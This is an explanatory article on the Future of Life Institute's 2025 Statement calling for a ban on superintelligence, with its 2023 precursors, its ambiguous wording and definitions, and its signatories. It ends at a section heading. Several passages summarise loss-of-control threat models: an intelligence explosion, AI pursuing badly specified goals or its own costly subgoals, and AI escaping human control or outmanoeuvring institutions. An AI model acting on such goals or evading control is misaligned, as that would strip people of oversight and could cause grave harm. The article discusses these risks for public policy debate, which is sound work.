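# The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: its demand, its signatories, its polling and its effects

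## What is the Statement, and what came before it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence public appeal for a ban on building AI that would far exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released it on 22 October 2025. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place at least until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

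More than 700 people had signed by the day of release, AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. FLI's website now dates its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), to 27 March 2026, but AFP had already covered the launch on 22 October 2025, as had Semafor in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

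In a short note above the sentence, FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which includes outperforming the best specialists. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches the full range of human intellectual abilities. Frontier AI is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In October 2025, nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

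Part of the worry about superintelligence is how quickly it could arrive. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and FLI's president, told Albergotti in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that once machines can do AI research better than people, enormous further improvements should follow very quickly. Researchers call this process an intelligence explosion. It might leave too little time between AGI and superintelligence for any legislature to react. Tegmark also worried about losing control. He cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect to lose control to machines that outsmart them. Tegmark thought no one had convincingly refuted Turing. These are forecasts, and many AI researchers reject them.

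By 2025 superintelligence was no longer only an academic question, because companies were openly trying to build it. FLI wrote in its note that "many leading AI companies" aimed to do so in the coming decade. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, gave a shorter timeline in September 2025, when he said that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to AFP. FLI feared that in such a race people could lose their economic usefulness, their freedoms and their control over events, and that the race could threaten national security and possibly lead to human extinction. In its press release, FLI also proposed building controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy or education instead.

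In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, AI researchers and people working in the industry called on governments to agree internationally on "red lines" for AI, meaning limits that nobody may cross. They wanted the agreement by the end of 2026, AFP reported.

### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Aguirre is its executive director. FLI says it aims to steer technologies that could transform the world towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks. It has worked mostly on AI, but also on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It makes grants, holds conferences, and lobbies in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations.

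The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has regularly used open letters from the start. The first, in 2015, grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico and asked for research into keeping AI beneficial. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it. *FLI Open Letters*, the institute's own list, gives 11,251 signatures for that letter and 34,378 for a letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. FLI's other texts include the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which are general rules for responsible development, and a 2018 pledge that machines should never decide to kill. At that point, FLI had not yet asked companies to stop building more capable general-purpose AI.

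### The pause letter of March 2023

It did so in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns to produce text by training on vast quantities of it. GPT-4 handled such a wide range of tasks that some researchers saw in it the first signs of AGI. FLI responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which became known as the pause letter.

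FLI called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. Training is the stage at which developers build a model by running data through it, so the demand did not affect products already on the market. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. It wrote that if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

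The letter also contained a plan for the six months. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the results. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers to set up what was missing:

- regulatory authorities for AI, with the means to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power;
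- watermarks and other ways of telling real material from synthetic;
- auditing, certification, and legal liability for harm;
- public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

Nobody could have built all this in six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded this within days in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it described the pause as a way to channel political will towards the longer task.

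FLI based its case for a pause on competition between the laboratories, which it described as racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It argued that each company might prefer to go slower but none could risk doing so alone, and that a joint pause would relieve the pressure. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." FLI cited as precedents fields in which societies had already held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

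FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The heads of two AI companies also signed: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

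The number of signatures grew quickly. Kahn (2023), writing in *Fortune*, counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, FLI had 27,565 by 5 May, and the letter's page, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), now shows 31,810. The early lists were unreliable. The letter is dated 22 March, but someone shared an embargoed copy on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that the signatures of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, were false. FLI then began to verify each new signatory.

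#### Objections to the letter

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter was "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do, shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines, and distracts from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted rules that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models.

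This criticism is partly right, since FLI's letter doesn't mention the people who label data or the artists whose work is used in training. But Gebru and colleagues overstated it when they wrote that FLI addressed "none of the ongoing harms", because they agreed with its demand for watermarking, which bears directly on synthetic media. FLI answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and listed regulations it had supported on discrimination and misleading claims. The real disagreement was over which harms should take priority and whether much more capable AI was coming at all. FLI admitted that it might be wrong about the second.

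Critics also found the letter vague. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI replied in its FAQs that one could use the total computation in a training run as a proxy and set a threshold. This is a workable answer, but it was not in the letter, and the FAQs gave no figure. Altman thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

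Some critics suspected the signatories' motives. GPT-4 was then widely thought to be the most powerful model, and Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a halt at that level would chiefly bind OpenAI and give its rivals time to catch up. He pointed out that many of the signatories had ties to such rivals. Musk was an obvious target because he had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018. His foundation had also given FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest donor on the institute's list, according to PC Gamer. But FLI received some $665 million in cryptocurrency that same year, so it hardly depended on Musk's money by 2023. FLI replied to the argument about rivals that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. If that is true, six months also limited how much safety work anyone could have done.

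Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, declined to sign the pause letter because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In an essay for TIME, he argued that people who cannot tell what they are creating do not know what they are doing and should stop. He wanted a halt with no end date because he expected the problem of giving AI safe goals to take decades. This was a minority position in 2023, but the 2025 Statement, like his proposal and unlike the pause letter, sets no date for its ban to expire.

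#### Why experts signed

For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper written in the spring of 2023, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway.

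They wanted the letter to draw attention. Some hoped to reach regulators or to correct the public's picture of AI. Others had developers in mind. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". They worried mostly about near-term problems, such as disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and engineers releasing products they did not understand. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, compared the industry to a civil engineer who builds a new kind of bridge and lets the public try it out. None of them thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market.

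The sample is small, and people willing to talk to two students about a controversial signature are unlikely to be typical, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. They also put the number of signatures above 50,000, far more than FLI has shown. Their main finding is still credible because it agrees with what prominent signatories said in public. Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore the warning, "but at least it was said". A signature on an open letter, including the Statement, is therefore weak evidence that the signer believes every line of it.

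Tegmark gave a similar account of FLI's aims. In September 2023 he told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites, and his key goal was to make the conversation legitimate. He was speaking in hindsight, six months after the demand had failed, and his account fits awkwardly with the FAQs FLI published in March. There, FLI wrote that the "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate. Perhaps FLI hoped for a pause without expecting one. Either way, Tegmark later counted the conversation, not the pause, as the letter's success.

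#### No laboratory paused

No laboratory agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. When the six months ended, Aguirre complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies acknowledged massive risks but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. Half a year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, "if anything", sped up and were making vast investments to train still larger systems.

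Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. But a gap between two large training runs is not a pause in the sense of FLI's letter. OpenAI made no public commitment that outsiders could verify, and it never presented its timetable as a response to FLI.

Governments did become more active on AI after the letter. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act, and the first global AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on cooperation. Tegmark also pointed to US Senate hearings and to polls in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The EU's law was already in preparation in March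 2023, when FLI named it among the initiatives it supported, and ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn politicians to the subject anyway. The letter did clearly start an argument in the press, and several signatories had signed it for that reason.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on reducing large-scale risks from AI, published a much shorter text. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which calls on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, on a par with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The idea of using one sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought that more people could agree on a sentence than on a long letter.

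The center explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, so it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A view is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Otherwise, a researcher who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and colleagues with the same worry may take the silence for disagreement and keep quiet as well. A public list of respected names can make it easier to speak up, because everyone can read it and knows that everyone else can too. FLI reused the phrase "common knowledge" in its note to the 2025 Statement.

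More than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed the extinction statement, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The leaders of the three best-known laboratories came next, in the order DW gave in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023): Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Bill Gates did, although he had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or in person, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed FLI.

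A sentence this short leaves out a great deal. It gives no account of how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, what anyone should do about it or who should do it, as DW remarked. For the "how", the center had shortly before summarised an argument by Bengio, who saw four routes to disaster:

- a malicious person instructs an AI to do harm;
- people specify a goal badly, and the AI pursues what they wrote instead of what they meant;
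- an AI given a broad goal adopts intermediate goals of its own that achieve it at too great a cost;
- competition among AIs favours the more selfish ones, much as natural selection does among animals.

Only the first of these requires anyone to intend harm. Bengio recommended more research and also wanted to forbid AI systems, for now, from pursuing goals in the real world. This was a kind of conditional prohibition, like the Statement he signed two years later.

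The British and US governments responded within days. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said the country must first mitigate its risks.

The heads of three AI companies signed the statement, which made it news but also made people distrust it, because they were warning that their own work might end the human race while continuing to do it. Some suspected public relations, since investors and customers might conclude that a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. A licensing scheme for dangerous AI, for instance, could suit large companies that can afford to comply and shut out smaller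 ones. Gebru objected that the people raising the alarm were the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch and others thought that talk of extinction diverted effort from known harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

Altman had given the sceptics some grounds for suspicion. He had often called for regulation, but when the EU drew up rules he threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe, then partly withdrew the threat, as DW recalled. One would expect this from a company that supported regulation only in general terms. But the sentence contains no licensing scheme or other rule that could favour a large company, and over a hundred professors of AI signed it, most of whom had nothing to gain from OpenAI's success. The suspicion may well be right about some of the executives, but it does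 not explain why the professors signed or bear on whether the risk is real.

The executives had certainly signed a statement containing the word "extinction", and campaigners remembered it. Hardin quotes Russell, when he signed the Statement in 2025, defending it as a modest request for safety measures, given that the developers themselves saw "a significant chance" of their technology wiping out humanity. The 2023 sentence does not go quite so far, since it calls the risk a priority without estimating its probability.

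## What exactly does the Statement demand?

The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it, one about scientific opinion and one about public support. It is 30 words long, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*.

FLI deliberately left the Statement's terms loose. Many people asked Tegmark why it doesn't define its words as carefully as a law would. In a post reproduced in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he answered that experts and legislators should work out the wording later, once there is political will for a ban. He made the same point to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposes the Statement, arguing that campaigners against child labour had not first defined "child" or "labour". The exchange appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence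 For Now* (2025) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and signed the Statement.

The loose wording also has a practical reason. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, by the organisers of another one-sentence appeal for a ban, explains that anyone who changes a word has to ask every earlier signatory to agree again. Critics regard the looseness as a serious flaw. The wording does settle some questions, though, and press reports often got those wrong.

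### A prohibition on development

The Statement calls for a prohibition, which implies a law, because only someone with authority over others can prohibit anything. However, it names no government, enforcer or penalty. Journalists tended to read it as a request to companies. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, wrote that the letter calls on the leading laboratories to halt their pursuit of superintelligence, and CBS News said it was "squarely aimed at" firms like Google, OpenAI and Meta. A ban would affect those firms first, but the demand doesn't mention them, and a company that stopped its own work would not be prohibiting others from continuing theirs.

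FLI didn't say where the prohibition should apply either. A law in one country would fit the wording, and so would a worldwide treaty. Other campaigners have been more specific. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would require each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders, and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, a September 2025 appeal from a roundtable of experts and scholars to Pope Leo XIV and other leaders, calls for a "binding international treaty" and an oversight body "with enforcement powers". The Statement, published less than six weeks later, doesn't call for a treaty or an oversight body.

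"Development" can mean anything from the first research idea to the finished product. Semafor took the demand to be a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". Bloomberg's version is hard to reconcile with the text. If only deployment mattered, a company could build a superintelligence and keep it in its own data centre, but a prohibition on development forbids that.

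Semafor's version may be right, depending on where development begins. Laboratories train a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and any of these could count as progress towards superintelligence. The draft treaty deals with this by also forbidding activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. FLI's sentence has no such clause, and signatories have interpreted it in quite different ways.

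### When could the ban end?

The words "not lifted before" make scientific consensus and public support necessary for ending the prohibition, but not sufficient. Even if scientists agreed and the public approved, a government could keep the ban, perhaps for military reasons, without violating the Statement.

Most paraphrases omit this point. In FLI's own press release, Hardin wrote of a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", with public buy-in as well. "Until" suggests that the ban ends as soon as the conditions hold. Hardin's wording also requires the technology to be safe, whereas the Statement requires scientists to agree that it will be, and they could be mistaken.

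Ball complained about the condition "until proven safe", and told his critics that he would have kept silent about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement and had assumed that FLI included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. But "proven" is Ball's word, not FLI's, and scientists often reach a consensus without a proof. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangerous things.

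#### "Will" or "can"

Read literally, the Statement's safety condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it *can* be. They must agree that a safe method exists and also expect the real developers to use it, even with competitors close behind them. An expert on machine learning might be confident about the method but have no idea how a particular company or government will behave. The test is therefore very demanding, and machine-learning research alone could not satisfy it.

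The Future of Life Institute probably did not mean to draw this distinction. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, issued with a coalition of campaign groups, repeats the demand almost word for word but uses "can be done safely and controllably" where the Statement uses "will". CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* also uses "can" in its summary of the Statement.

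The appeal to the Pope varies in the same way. It is connected with a Vatican-sponsored meeting that began on 12 September, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025). One copy has "will be done safely and controllably", exactly as in the Statement, and another, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, has "can be done". The match is too close to be a coincidence, but it's unclear who borrowed from whom, because FLI's text had been circulating privately for some time, according to a comment on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*. People who treated the two verbs as interchangeable probably did not choose "will" with great care, although it is the word that people signed.

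#### "Safely and controllably"

FLI asks for both safety and controllability, and a system could have one without the other. An AI that obeyed a dictator's every order would be controllable but hardly safe. One that looked after people well might be safe, but it would still fail the test if nobody could switch it off. Bengio set a very high standard for safety when he signed. Hardin quotes him as wanting systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or malicious use. A scientist who considered only misalignment could declare the condition met much sooner than Bengio would.

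#### Who decides that there is consensus and buy-in?

The Statement gives no figure for "broad" consensus and doesn't specify which scientists count. AI researchers are the obvious candidates, but many of them work for the companies that a ban would restrict. The Statement also doesn't define "strong public buy-in", which could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a series of favorable polls, and the public could be American or global. In CyberScoop's summary, the public is no longer a separate judge, because it is scientists who must agree that superintelligence can be created "in a manner the public supports".

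FLI's pollster, Bryson Gillette, did have to define buy-in. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) counts people as "bought in" if they want companies to develop the technology through normal business processes or as fast as possible. It counts them as "not bought in" if they would never allow it, or would allow it only after someone has confirmed that it is safe. This makes sense as a measure of opinion in 2025, but it would work badly as a test for lifting the ban, because many of those waiting for confirmation might change their minds once scientists reached a consensus that the technology was safe.

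### Three definitions of superintelligence

The prohibition's scope depends mainly on the definition of superintelligence, and FLI used three at the launch. One is in the context note above the Statement, another is in the press release, and the third is in the description that poll respondents read, which used the term "Superhuman AI".

| Where FLI used it | Whom the AI must outperform | By how much | On how many cognitive tasks |
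|---|---|---|---|
| Context note | all humans | significantly | essentially all |
| Press release | all humans | any margin | most |
| Poll | the best humans | significantly | virtually all |

"Essentially all" and "virtually all" mean much the same, but "most" sets a lower bar. Suppose a regulator listed 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beat every human at 60 of them, often narrowly, but did worse than a competent professional at the other 40. That model is a superintelligence under the press release's definition, so the ban applies to it. The other two definitions permit it and a good deal of further progress.

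Real AI systems are uneven too. Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described a benchmark of real computer-based projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video game development. The most capable AI agent could automate only 2.5% of them, although AI systems scored highly on narrower tests. The center already saw signs of steady improvement. A more advanced system could prove major theorems but still fall short of professional standards in much of its other work.

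This system is not superintelligent by the context note, because competent professionals still beat it at many cognitive tasks. It isn't by the poll's definition either, but that case is less clear because respondents also read a list of six things that Superhuman AI would do. One was to solve mathematical and philosophical problems "humans have struggled with for centuries". If one of the system's theorems had been open for that long, a respondent who treated the list as warning signs could reasonably count the mathematical half of that item as met. The other items included outmanoeuvring human organisations and running global logistics better than human-led institutions, and the system might manage neither.

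The press release does not make clear whether the ban would apply to the system, because that depends on which tasks are counted. If a regulator chose competition problems, exam questions and well-defined calculations, the system might beat every human at most of them, and the ban would apply. If the regulator chose tasks from an ordinary office, with its vague instructions and unfinished projects, the system would fall far short of that threshold.

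Ball raised a similar difficulty in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate hosted by Shapira. He described an AI that had largely solved mathematics, was speeding up several sciences, and was a better programmer and legal reasoner than anyone alive. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it need not be dangerous, but he worried that any definition in a statute would cover useful systems like this one. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" might well cover it, though "essentially all" might not, at least as the signatory Jeffrey Ladish understood the phrase. He took it to mean AI that can also outthink people at persuasion, hacking and politics, rather than AI "limited to math and coding".

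"All humans" is also ambiguous, since it can mean each person individually or everyone together. Nolan chose the second meaning and defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms "the entirety of humanity" at most cognitive tasks. That standard is much harder to meet, because a system could surpass every individual mathematician and still achieve less than the whole profession.

The context note is the best candidate for the official definition because it appears directly above the sentence that people sign. Under that definition, the prohibition would not cover a system that proves theorems but struggles with ordinary office work. It could still cover work on that system's successor, depending on how early "development" begins.

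### How signatories read it

Russell has given the mildest interpretation by a leading signatory. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said in the launch press release, calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But Tegmark said in the same release that "experts want to ban it", and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) titled its next newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The Center for AI Safety preferred "moratorium". Russell has a point, since people usually expect a ban to be permanent and a moratorium to end on a set date, and the Statement's prohibition is neither permanent nor tied to a date. Until somebody meets its conditions, though, it would forbid the same things as a ban.

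Tegmark has defended a view close to Russell's in more detail. He compares the demand to the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration, which one could describe as a strict ban on selling any drug that has not passed clinical trials. In the debate with Ball, he said that a law like this would not need to define superintelligence. It would list the harms that society refuses to accept, and a company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause them. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban on superintelligence.

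Ball was right that the Statement's demand differs from FDA approval. A drug company may develop a medicine before the FDA approves it, and has to, because the medicine must exist before it can be tested. The FDA also judges one product at a time and doesn't consider whether the public wants it. Tegmark's other example, nuclear power, is closer to the Statement. As he described the rules, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. But those rules have no equivalent of the Statement's requirement for public buy-in.

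Mowshowitz reads the sentence narrowly. He thinks it forbids an action only if there is a substantial chance that the action would be "the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being", meaning the last step toward it. On this reading, ordinary AI development could continue. He added that the Statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect the industry in that time. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it is less reassuring for a company that expects to build superintelligence in two years, because its next training run might be the last step.

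Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, propose a far broader ban based on the same sentence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote the Statement and offer their draft agreement as an example of what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". They would halt AI progress well before superintelligence, because an AI that could automate AI research might set off an intelligence explosion. They would limit new training runs to less computation than was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. In 2025, MIRI's ban would have stopped most of the leading AI projects, while Mowshowitz's version would have barely affected the industry.

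MIRI's president, Nate Soares, signed the Statement although he would have written a different one. According to Mowshowitz, Soares wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", in which people who nearly agree quarrel over minor points. Mowshowitz gave the same reason for signing it himself. Other signatories read the text more loosely. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, commented only that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, and said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. A chatbot can do all of that without being superintelligent under any of FLI's definitions, so his remark is better evidence of what he dislikes about the industry than of what the Statement would prohibit.

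### What the Statement leaves alone

The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so every weaker system would stay legal, including a chess program that beats every grandmaster but is superhuman at only that task. FLI opened its context note by praising "innovative AI tools" that may bring health and prosperity, and several signatories also distinguished such tools from superintelligence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted people to "rapidly develop" tools that cure diseases, and Harari thought that controllable tools would bring the benefits of AI more reliably than superintelligence. Tegmark would let companies and countries use such tools even to pursue economic and military dominance.

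FLI never defined a tool, however, and much AI is neither a narrow tool nor a superintelligence. The poll used the term "Expert-level AI" for autonomous systems in between, which perform as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of work. They might run a company's strategy for years or carry out a research project without guidance. The Statement does not prohibit these systems as such, even though they could put many people out of work and might later help to build a superintelligence.

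Some signatories would clearly like to go further. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, argued in his comment on AGI that nobody should unleash a technology "smarter, faster, stronger and just as lethal as humanity" without knowing that it cannot escape human control. Aguirre objected to "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". Both described systems that could arrive well before AI surpasses everyone at essentially everything, and a government could adopt the Statement word for word and still allow such systems.

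## Who signed, and who did not?

TIME reported that FLI kept the Statement short to attract a wide range of signatories. According to Mowshowitz, the first ten names on the online list were the AI scientists Bengio, Hinton and Russell; the businessmen Wozniak and Richard Branson; the right-wing commentators Bannon and Glenn Beck; the former security officials Susan Rice and Mike Mullen; and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

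They signed for very different reasons, and some of the people with the most power over AI didn't sign at all.

### Scientists

The center described two signatories as the most cited scientists of all time, probably meaning Hinton and Bengio. Nolan reported that Bengio thought frontier AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. In his comment for the launch, Bengio discussed how to "safely advance toward" superintelligence rather than rejecting it outright, and he wanted the public to have a much stronger say in the decision. Russell focused on the risk of extinction, which the developers themselves had acknowledged.

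The list also includes Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Opponents of a ban often argue that China would carry on anyway, so a famous Chinese computer scientist was a valuable signatory for FLI. But Yao signed as an individual, and his signature is little evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced five Nobel laureates at the launch. They appear to be Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn, all of whom Hardin names in the press release. The Nobel committee gave the 2017 Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which Fihn led at the time, not to her, so counting her as a laureate is generous. By the end of October, FLI counted eight laureates.

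Of the five, only Hinton won his prize for work on AI. Wilczek won for explaining how quarks interact, and Mather for measuring radiation left over from the Big Bang. Wilczek and Mather add prestige, but neither has special authority on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Acemoglu's expertise is closer to the subject, since he has spent much of his career studying how technology affects wages and power.

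### Former officials and politicians

Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest post in the American military, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Rice was Obama's national security adviser and later ran the Domestic Policy Council under Joe Biden, as Gizmodo noted. Neither gave a reason for signing in the press release, but Mark Beall, who once worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, did. He wrote that prudence demands listening when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build themselves bunkers, and he called superintelligence without safeguards "power without moral restraint".

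Tristan Harris, who campaigns against the harms of social media and AI, explained his decision to sign by arguing that neither the United States nor China "wins" if it builds something much smarter than itself that it cannot control. As evidence that the two governments could cooperate on this, he said that Xi Jinping had personally asked Biden for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The precedent is useful but rather weak, because neither government wanted to hand its nuclear weapons to a computer anyway, whereas both have strong reasons to want the most capable AI.

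Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the statement. She wrote that pursuing superintelligence could undermine "the very foundations of our common humanity", and she asked for AI that serves dignity and justice. According to CBS News, several British and European parliamentarians also signed.

FLI listed seven former members of the US Congress, from both parties. It is less clear whether any serving member signed. Mowshowitz includes remarks by Don Beyer, a sitting congressman, among the "comments by signers", but FLI's newsletter did not mention him, even though his signature would have been good publicity. Beyer also called the signatories "these leading thinkers", which sounds as though he was not one of them.

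Most of the politicians and security officials FLI highlighted had left office. They know how governments work, and they can endorse a ban without having to defend it to a party leader or draft the law.

### Founders, artists and royalty

Wozniak had also signed the pause letter in 2023. He and Branson were the best-known business figures on the list, and FLI's newsletter also lists André Hoffmann, whose family controls the drug company Roche. The artists included the actors Stephen Fry, Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musicians Kate Bush, Grimes and will.i.am. Some of them are not hostile to AI. CBS News pointed out that will.i.am had otherwise embraced it for making music.

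Gordon-Levitt wrote about children, addictive content and advertising money. His wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board before the 2023 crisis in which Altman briefly lost his job. Fry wrote about superintelligence itself, which he called "a frontier too far" because it would be a power that people could neither understand nor control.

Prince Harry signed with his wife, Meghan, and wrote that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it". FLI described the couple as digital safety advocates. They have no technical expertise, but they attracted a lot of publicity. The headlines of Nolan's article and Gizmodo's begin with Harry's name, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* begins with Meghan's. A list of computer scientists alone would probably have received much less coverage.

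### The populist right

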